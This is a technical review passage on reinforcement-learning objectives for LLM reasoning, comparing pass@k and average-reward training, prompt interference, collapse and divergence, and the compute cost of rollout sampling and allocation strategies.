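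A standard penalty for moving away from the starting model preserves variety but limits accuracy. Huang and colleagues propose a penalty that applies only to correct answers. It compares the change in each correct answer's log-probability with the average change for all correct answers in the group, so the model can make them all more likely without a penalty. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH, this penalty led to higher accuracy than the standard one and preserved about as much variety among correct answers. Models trained without any penalty did well on problems like those in the training set but collapsed on the much harder Apex 2025 set.

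### Strategies shared across prompts

Pass@k at large k is a more direct test of whether a model can still reach correct answers. Several studies have found that average-reward training raises pass@1 but leaves the model behind its starting version at large k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls this pass@k inversion and considers entropy collapse a symptom of it, but not a sufficient explanation. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as checked math answers.)

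*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) traces the inversion to strategies that many prompts share. Suppose that strategy A solves 60% of prompts, strategy B solves the other 40%, and the model cannot tell in advance which one a prompt needs. The share of attempts that use A then determines both measures.

| Share of attempts using A | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.6% |
| 51.4% (best for pass@8) | 50.3% | 99.6% |
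| 90% | 58% | 82.8% |
| 100% (best for pass@1) | 60% | 60% |

Average-reward training moves the model toward strategy A and eventually makes it useless on 40% of prompts. Training for pass@8 keeps both strategies but lowers pass@1 by almost ten points. This example therefore supports both the claim that tail objectives protect diversity and the claim that they harm single-answer accuracy.

Liu proves that when each strategy is the only one that solves some prompts, any gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one prompt. If the loss falls on the hardest prompts, the starting model must have a higher pass@k than the trained one at large k. The result depends on this specialization, because favoring a strategy that works on almost every prompt can raise pass@1 without lowering the success rate on any of them. Liu also assumes that the set of strategies and their success rates are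 fixed. The conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot extend what a model can solve is therefore partly built into the assumptions.

Liu also proves that with a separate tabular policy for each prompt, exact average-reward updates never lower any prompt's success rate, so no inversion occurs. RiskPO's theorem uses such a policy, so it excludes the interaction between prompts that causes the inversion in Liu's analysis.

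*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes a related argument about wasted updates. A group of eight answers provides a learning signal only if at least one succeeds, and a prompt with a true success rate of 1/8 already has a pass@256 of almost 100%. Further training on that prompt cannot improve pass@256 but still sharpens the policy. The argument is weaker for very hard prompts, because a model with a success rate of 0.5% has about a 4% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 72%.

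The inversion can also depend on the limit on answer length. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with its starting model on 1,000 prompts. Their pass@k curves did not cross with a limit of 8,000 tokens, crossed visibly but without statistical support at 16,000, and crossed with statistical support at 32,000. Starting models tend to write longer answers, so a tight limit cuts off more of their answers.

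Ren and colleagues trained RiskPO with a limit of 3,072 tokens. They interpret its lead over GRPO, which grows from pass@1 to pass@16, as a sign of new solution strategies. To show that RiskPO solves problems the starting model cannot, they would need to compare it with that model at larger k and with a generous token limit.

### Prompt interference

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* explains, without relying on a fixed list of strategies, how pass@k training can lower pass@1. For a single prompt with success rate p, the gradients of both objectives point in the same direction. They can conflict only after averaging over prompts that share parameters. Two prompts interfere negatively when a small update that raises the success rate on one lowers it on the other.

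Let J₁ and J_k be pass@1 and pass@k averaged over all prompts. The agreement score of a prompt x is the inner product

a(x) = ⟨∇p(x), ∇J₁⟩,

which is negative if improving that prompt tends to lower average pass@1. Writing W(x) for the pass@k prompt weight, k(1 − p)^(k−1), Proposition 4.1 states that

⟨∇J_k, ∇J₁⟩ = E[W(x) a(x)] = E[W(x)] ‖∇J₁‖² + Cov(W(x), a(x)).

When this is negative, a small step that raises pass@k lowers pass@1. The first term on the right is never negative, so a conflict requires large weights on prompts with negative scores. Suppose 90% of prompts have a success rate of 85% and a score of 1, while 10% have a success rate of 5% and a score of −2. The unweighted average score is 0.7. For k = 8, the hard prompts have a weight of about 5.6 and the easy ones about 0.00001, so the weighted average is −1.1.

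A larger k can turn agreement into conflict. Suppose that prompts with scores of −m or lower make up at least a fraction q of the total and have success rates of at most ε, while all others have success rates of at least δ, which is larger than ε. If G² is an upper limit on the average squared length of the score function, the objectives must conflict once k exceeds

1 + log((1 − q)G² / (qm)) / log((1 − ε)/(1 − δ)).

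With q = 0.1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.8 and m equal to a tenth of G², this threshold is 3.99, so k = 4 is enough. The paper acknowledges that hard and easy prompts may not separate this cleanly.

The inner product describes only an infinitely small step. Proposition 4.6 covers a real one, which adds η∇J_k to the parameters. Let D be m times the pass@k weight on the strongly conflicting prompts minus G² times the weight on all others, with both weights averaged over the full set of prompts. If D is positive and

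η < min( 2D / (k²G²L₁), 1/L_k ),

the step lowers pass@1 and raises pass@k. The constants L₁ and L_k limit how quickly the two gradients can change. The proposition assumes exact gradients, so the trade-off does not depend on sampling noise. It guarantees the trade-off for small steps and leaves the effect of larger ones open.

The paper first looked for such conflicts in two reasoning models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using gradients for the final hidden layer. It drew 2,000 MATH problems and kept only the easy and hard ones. For the Llama model, it kept 464 easy problems, with success rates above 85%, and 86 hard ones, with rates below 10%. Hard problems tended to have negative scores, and applying the pass@k weights changed the average score from 0.0028 to −0.0011. The Qwen model's average also turned negative, even though only 29 of its 656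 problems were hard. Leaving out problems of medium difficulty makes a conflict easier to find, so this test shows that interference exists but not how common it is.

A training experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five runs and tested it on 500 held-out problems. In the table, a cosine of 1 means the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients have the same direction, and a negative cosine means they conflict.

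| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine between gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | 0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Pass@1 fell by 2.4 points and pass@8 rose by 1.65, each with a margin of about half a point. The cosine turned negative early and stayed negative while pass@1 fell, as the theory predicts. The experiment covers one small model and trained only 2.6 million added parameters, so conflicts may differ when all parameters are trained.

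Chen, Qin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Their pass@k training did not lower pass@1 and sometimes raised it, which they take as a sign that the two objectives point in a similar direction. Proposition 4.1 allows for both results, because the gradients cannot conflict at any k if no prompt has a negative agreement score. With PKPO, Walder and Karkhanis found lower pass@1 on MATH but higher pass@1 on ARC puzzles.

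Gradient noise, as well as interference, can lower pass@1. Noise probably caused part of PKPO's drop in pass@1, since centering recovered most of it. A developer can distinguish the two causes by measuring agreement scores on hard prompts. If the scores are negative, a better baseline will not remove the interference, and the paper suggests limiting the weights on those prompts or training for both objectives together.

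### Pass@k as a diagnostic or an objective

Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that pass@k is useful for diagnosing poor exploration but unsuitable as a training objective, partly because its learning signal vanishes when the success rate is close to zero, where exploration matters most.

Yu's other argument concerns a policy that has already concentrated on a few answers. For a single prompt,

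pass@k − pass@1 = (1 − p) − (1 − p)^k,

which approaches zero as p approaches either 0 or 1, so pass@k becomes nearly the same objective as pass@1.

In the example with strategies A and B, if 90% of attempts use A, 10% of attempts on prompts that need B still succeed, and the pass@8 gradient strongly favors B. At 99.9%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight include an attempt that uses B. At 100%, the model never samples B and cannot recover it. Pass@k training can therefore prevent a loss of variety but cannot reverse a complete one.

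Average-reward training also lacks a signal when success rates are near zero, and it gives rare successes up to k times less weight than pass@k training does, so the objection applies more strongly to it. In Chen, Qin and colleagues' puzzle experiments, pass@k training followed by ordinary training gave the best pass@1, which is also evidence against ruling out pass@k training in general. Yu's argument is more convincing as a reason to start pass@k training early and to add another source of exploration when success rates are close to zero.

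### Collapse, divergence and noise

Researchers use "collapse" and "instability" for several problems that need different remedies. The main signs differ:

| | Average reward | Policy entropy | Pass@k at large k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Rises, then levels off | Falls quickly | Falls or stops improving |
| Divergence | Falls sharply without recovering | Can rise or fall | Falls |
| Noisy but sound training | Fluctuates around a rising trend | Fluctuates without a rapid fall | Holds steady or rises |

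GRPO collapsed into copying programs, while RiskPO's slightly larger reward fluctuations fit noisy but sound training. The fall in pass@1 in the prompt interference experiment fits none of these rows. Pass@8 rose throughout, and all five runs gave similar results, so the model was improving at the objective it was trained on.

Entropy can rise while a model gets worse. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* shows that when the gradients of sampled answers are similar enough, penalties on failed answers can lower the probability of every sampled answer, including the correct ones. The lost probability must go to answers that were not sampled, which can raise entropy. Developers therefore need to track reward and entropy together.

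Melo, Abate and Gal (2025) address divergence, which they call policy collapse, in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*. GRPO's accuracy on MATH broke down with a higher learning rate and smaller batches. Their method, CAPO, uses the curvature of the model's last layer to predict how much each sample would shift the objective and the policy's probabilities. It then leaves out tokens that would cause an abrupt change.

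CAPO remained stable under the aggressive settings while rejecting fewer than 8% of tokens, and it needed up to 30 times fewer samples than GRPO with its usual cautious settings. This is good evidence that a few tokens can destabilize training, but the experiment measured accuracy, not the variety of answers. CAPO might also work less well with a tail objective, which gives rare successes the largest weights, so they tend to cause the largest shifts. A filter against abrupt changes could therefore remove the answers that the objective is meant to reinforce.

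## What tail training costs in compute

Each training step has a generation phase, in which the model writes rollouts, and an update phase, which computes gradients and changes the parameters. Tail objectives and filters such as CAPO's discard rollouts after the model has written them, so they save compute only in the update phase.

### The cost of a contributing rollout

Suppose generating a rollout takes 1 unit of compute and computing its gradient takes 0.5. The table compares ordinary training on a group of 16 with a tail objective at α = 1/8.

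| Training | Generated | Used in the update | Total cost | Cost per contributing rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 16 | 16 | 16 + 8 = 24 | 1.5 |
| Tail, same group size | 16 | 2 | 16 + 1 = 17 | 8.5 |
| Tail, 16 contributing rollouts | 128 | 16 | 128 + 8 = 136 | 8.5 |

Discarding seven eighths of the rollouts makes the step only 29% cheaper. Collecting 16 contributing rollouts costs about 5.7 times as much as an ordinary step. If generation accounts for a share s of an ordinary step's cost, this ratio is

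s/α + (1 − s),

which approaches 1/α as generation takes over the budget. Centered weights avoid discarding rollouts, so a step costs the full 24 units. As the section on baselines explained, however, most of those rollouts then share one weight and add little information.

In most measurements, s is well above one half. *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) found that generation took 50% to 76% of step time for 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) gives 70% to 80% for typical training tasks. Long answers raise the share further. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, *History Rhymes* (2025) measured 91% for a math model and 84% for a programming model, and with limits of 32,000 or more the share exceeded 95%. At α = 1/8,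 shares of 50% and 95% give compute ratios of 4.5 and 7.7.

Discarding rollouts saves time only in the update, because all of them must be generated and scored before anyone can tell which are in the tail. *RollPacker* (2025) describes runs in which scoring took 5% to 13% of the time and the update took 21% to 23%, so even a method that discarded nearly every rollout could have saved no more than the update's share.

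Generation time can grow more slowly than the number of rollouts. In a synchronous system, every processor waits for the longest answer. Gholipour and colleagues found that processors sat idle for 17% to 57% of the generation phase, and additional short answers could fill some of that time. Small models also leave hardware underused. When Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, raised simultaneous rollouts from 8 to 512, generation time per token fell by a factor of 21, but the update ran out of memory above 32 rollouts per processor. The savings end once the hardware is busy. Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, observed that generation time grew linearly with batch size above a threshold.

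To shorten the wait, the scheduler in *TAILROLL* stops the longest answer once enough others in its group have finished, and leaves the partial answer out of the update. Average reward remained comparable over 300 steps, but this rule could harm a tail objective. If runaway answers are often the worst ones, or long proofs the best, it removes the answers that the objective depends on.

### Down-sampling rollouts

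Average-reward training can benefit from discarding rollouts on purpose. Xu and colleagues generate n rollouts per prompt and update on the m whose rewards have the largest variance. They prove that this subset consists of some of the highest and some of the lowest rewards, so a program can find it by sorting. With right-or-wrong rewards, the subset contains equal numbers of correct and wrong answers if the group has enough of both.

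Xu and colleagues compared the method with ordinary GRPO across six combinations of model, task and hardware, and it reached GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times as fast in each. In four of them, both methods updated on the same number of rollouts, but the new method generated more. The speedup accounts for this extra generation because it is measured in elapsed time. In the other two, both methods generated the same number of rollouts, and GRPO took longer to update because it used all of them. Updating on only some of the generated rollouts can therefore save time, at least where memory limits the update.

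Part of the gain may come from a change in the objective. Take right-or-wrong rewards and a subset that is half correct. Standardizing the rewards gives weights of +1 and −1. The average score function is ∇p/p for correct answers and −∇p/(1 − p) for wrong ones, so the expected update is

½ ∇p/p + ½ ∇p/(1 − p) = ∇p / (2p(1 − p)).

At a success rate of 50%, this prompt weight is 2, the same as GRPO's. At 10%, it is 5.6, compared with 3.3 for GRPO. Down-sampling puts more emphasis than GRPO on hard prompts and, to the same degree, on nearly solved ones. The formula describes the experiments only roughly because they gave partial credit for formatting.

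Xu and colleagues also tried keeping only the highest rewards, which did worse than keeping both the highest and lowest. They attribute this to the loss of negative feedback. The result is weak evidence against upper-tail objectives, because the method recomputes the mean from only the rollouts it keeps. In the invented group of eight, the four best rewards are 5, 6, 7 and 12, with a mean of 7.5, so three of those four answers would get negative weights for falling below that mean.

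### Filtering whole groups

*DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, which discards zero-variance groups and draws new prompts until the batch is full. *DAPO* added it after several other changes to the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 42% to 50%.

The discarded zero-variance groups would have contributed nothing to the gradient, so filtering them out leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged. Replacing them with groups that do contribute lowers the noise and makes the update larger. An unfiltered run could get the same gradient, up to scale, by sampling as many prompts and skipping the update for the zero-variance groups. A fair control for dynamic sampling is therefore an unfiltered run with a larger batch than the filtered run's.

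Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups have zero variance on Big-Math. At that rate, filling a batch takes about 1.8 times as many rollouts as it would with no such groups. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling can generate three to nine times as many samples per batch, though many of these came from useful groups that no longer fit into the batch and were saved for the next one.

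*DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training, because the longest answers determine how long generation takes. This holds only if the system is synchronous and has idle capacity. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling added more than 25% to the time per step and limited accuracy after about step 75. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove a prompt's correct answers and leave the wrong ones, but this does not fit DAPO's rule, which keeps or drops all of a prompt's answers together.

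*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) makes a different objection. It proves that on hard prompts, filtering greatly increases the average weight of wrong answers but hardly changes that of correct ones, and concludes that the model learns mainly to avoid its mistakes. But filtering also makes correct answers more common in the batch, which the averages don't reflect. At a success rate of 1% with groups of 16, their share rises from 1% to 6.7%. The weights in every remaining group still sum to zero, so the total influence of correct and wrong answers grows by the same factor.

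### Allocating rollouts across prompts

A developer can also decide in advance how many rollouts each prompt deserves. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of one rollout's contribution to the gradient for prompt i. With nᵢ rollouts, the variance of their average is σᵢ²/nᵢ. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Allocate, How to Learn?*, minimize the total over N prompts,

Σ σᵢ²/nᵢ, subject to Σ nᵢ = B.

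One more rollout for prompt i lowers the total by about σᵢ²/nᵢ². At the optimum this gain must be the same for every prompt, since otherwise moving a rollout from one prompt to another would help. Hence nᵢ is proportional to σᵢ:

nᵢ = B σᵢ / Σ σⱼ.

The total variance is then (Σ σᵢ)²/B, compared with N Σ σᵢ²/B for an equal split. If each rollout for prompt i uses compute cᵢ, which may vary with answer length, then by the same argument nᵢ should be proportional to σᵢ/√cᵢ.

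The standard deviation σ of a single rollout's gradient is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) when rewards are right-or-wrong, the baseline is the success rate p, and score functions have similar norms. Suppose two prompts with success rates of 50% and 5% share 32 rollouts. Allocating rollouts in proportion to σ gives them 22 and 10, which lowers the total variance by 13% compared with 16 each.

In practice, Fang and colleagues allocate rollouts in proportion to p(1 − p), without the square root. Under the same assumptions this is proportional to σᵢ², so the formula gives the same variance as an equal split. In the example, the first prompt would get 27 rollouts and the second 5. But Fang and colleagues also limit each prompt to between 8 and 24 rollouts, which changes the split to 24 and 8 and reduces the variance by 12% compared with an equal split. They justify p(1 − p) by arguing that prompts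 with mixed results tend to have higher policy entropy and therefore larger gradients, which would bring their rule closer to the optimum. Adding the allocation alone to GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six math tests from 37.2% to 38.4%.

### Does the rule hold for a tail objective?

The derivation also applies to a tail objective, as long as σᵢ is the standard deviation of the tail gradient, because it doesn't assume that the objective is the average reward. For right-or-wrong rewards, that means multiplying √(p(1 − p)) by the objective's prompt weight. The table shows how many rollouts a prompt should get for each one that goes to a prompt the model solves half the time.

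| Success rate p | Average reward | Log p (MaxRL's limit) | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 9.9 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.000008 |

An allocation designed for the average reward would give too few rollouts to the prompts that matter most for pass@8. Lower-tail CVaR at α = 0.1 requires the opposite emphasis, with no rollouts for prompts below a 90% success rate. For graded rewards and a known quantile, σᵢ² for the CVaR gradient is about Tᵢ/α, where Tᵢ is T from the earlier variance formula, calculated for prompt i. Since α is the same for all prompts, each prompt should get rollouts in proportion to √Tᵢ.

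The formula σᵢ²/nᵢ assumes that rollouts contribute independently with fixed weights, but max@k weights and estimated quantiles depend on the whole group. In MaxRL and TailRL, changing the group size also changes the objective. The developer also has to know σᵢ, but a prompt with no successes so far appears to have zero variance, even though it may be one of the most important for the upper tail.

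Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, address the second problem while training for log p. One version estimates success rates from earlier rollouts, starting from a prior so that no estimate is ever zero. It allocates rollouts in proportion to 1/√p, close to the optimum for hard prompts, and applies the remaining factor of 1/√p as a weight. Another version needs no estimate. It continues sampling a prompt until it has enough correct and wrong answers or reaches 32 rollouts, and then updates on four of them. Getting at least one of each takes an average of

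1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

rollouts, according to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025). This is 3 at a success rate of 50%, 20 at 5% and 100 at 1%.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the sequential version reached an average accuracy of 47.6% on math tests. GRPO reached 45.3%, 46.1% and 47.3% with 4, 8 and 16 rollouts per prompt. The sequential version generated about 8 to 10 rollouts per prompt, so the most relevant comparison is with GRPO at 8, which it beat by 1.5 points. Its compute use rose again late in training, because wrong answers had become rare and finding them took more rollouts.

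VIGOR, the method from *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, keeps total generation fixed, starting with a few rollouts for every prompt and repeatedly giving more to those with the highest observed reward variance. It reached a target accuracy on math with up to 2.3 times fewer rollouts than GRPO, and matched GRPO's final result on programming with 1.49 times fewer. However, this selection could hurt pass@k. If the first stage had four rollouts, a prompt with a 5% success rate would show no success 81% of the time, and would then probably get no more rollouts.

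### Larger groups or more prompts

For a fixed total of B rollouts, larger groups mean fewer prompts. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, separate the two sources of noise. Let V_within be the average gradient variance among answers to one prompt, and V_between the variance of the average gradient from prompt to prompt. Averaging m rollouts for one prompt leaves a variance of V_within/m + V_between. Averaging over B/m prompts then gives

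total variance = V_within/B + (m/B) V_between.

With a fixed baseline for each prompt, one rollout per prompt is therefore best. If V_between is 5% of V_within, groups of 8 have a third more variance than single rollouts, and groups of 64 have four times as much.

Choi and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model. They compared one rollout for each of B prompts with eight rollouts for each of B/8 prompts, using success rates measured beforehand as baselines. Eight rollouts per prompt gave higher estimated gradient variance at all 20 training steps, and the gap was wider when the prompts came from several fields. They estimated variance with the same approximate measure from Adam's running averages that Takashiro and colleagues used.

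The baseline is normally computed from the group as well, a benefit that the experiment left out but a second comparison included. With equal compute, RLOO with two rollouts per prompt did about as well as DAPO with eight, scoring 56.4% against 56.8% on one model and 48.3% against 48.0% on another. Using more prompts apparently made up for a much worse baseline.

Pu and colleagues, who favor large groups for hard tasks, choose the group size from the desired chance τ of seeing at least one success:

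n ≈ log(1 − τ) / log(1 − p).

For an 80% chance of at least one success, a prompt needs about 32 rollouts at a success rate of 5% and 160 at 1%. But with plenty of equally hard prompts, splitting the rollouts among them produces more useful groups, meaning those with both successes and failures. At 5%, four groups of 8 yield an average of 1.35 useful groups, compared with 0.81 for a single group of 32. Large groups make more sense in Pu and colleagues' setting, where an interactive environment offers few tasks and training must return to them repeatedly.

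A tail objective changes this balance in two ways. A smaller α raises the variance within prompts, and if that variance grows faster than the variance between prompts, the relative penalty for large groups falls. Max@k weights also need at least k rollouts per prompt, or k + 1 with MaxPO's baseline. The pass@k gradient is the ordinary gradient times a prompt weight, so a developer with a good outside estimate of p could train for pass@k with one rollout per prompt.

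### Which comparisons match compute

Published comparisons hold different quantities equal, and runs with the same number of training steps can differ greatly in how much they generate. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* warns that "steps" under dynamic sampling usually means updates, and that there can be five times as many sampling rounds as updates.

| Comparison | Held equal | Is generation matched? |
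|---|---|---|
| PKPO and ordinary training | 16 rollouts per prompt | Yes, per step |
| MaxPO, PKPO and GRPO | 8 rollouts per prompt | Yes, per step |
| RePULSe and its alternatives | Total samples | Yes, with half as many policy updates for RePULSe |
| VIGOR and GRPO | Total rollouts | Yes |
| Down-sampling and GRPO | Elapsed time | Included in the time |
| Sequential Reinforce-Ada and GRPO with 4 rollouts | Training steps and update size | No |
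| DAPO and DeepSeek's earlier 32B model | Benchmark and starting model | No, the comparison counts updates |

DAPO scored 50% on AIME 2024 after half as many updates as DeepSeek's model, which scored 47%. It did not necessarily use less compute, because each update may have required several times as many rollouts as the batch contained. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, a step of the sequential version took 290 seconds for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 102 for GRPO with four rollouts. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the times were 375 and 236 seconds. Extra generation added proportionally less time for the larger model because the update took 85 of GRPO's 236 seconds.

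The comparisons of PKPO and MaxPO with average-reward training are fairer. Both sides generate the same number of rollouts, so the results already include the effect of the tail method's higher noise. Their gains are consistent with the worst-case bound, under which max@k can need k times as many samples as the average. In MaxRL's maze experiments and TailRL's object-localization test, the average-reward methods did worse despite generating far more rollouts.

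Objectives trained with the same number of rollouts can still use different amounts of compute, because answers differ in length. *History Rhymes* reports that answers tend to get longer during training. If one objective produced answers 30% longer than another's, it would generate 30% more tokens from the same number of rollouts. Counting all generated tokens, including those in discarded groups, would account for this difference.
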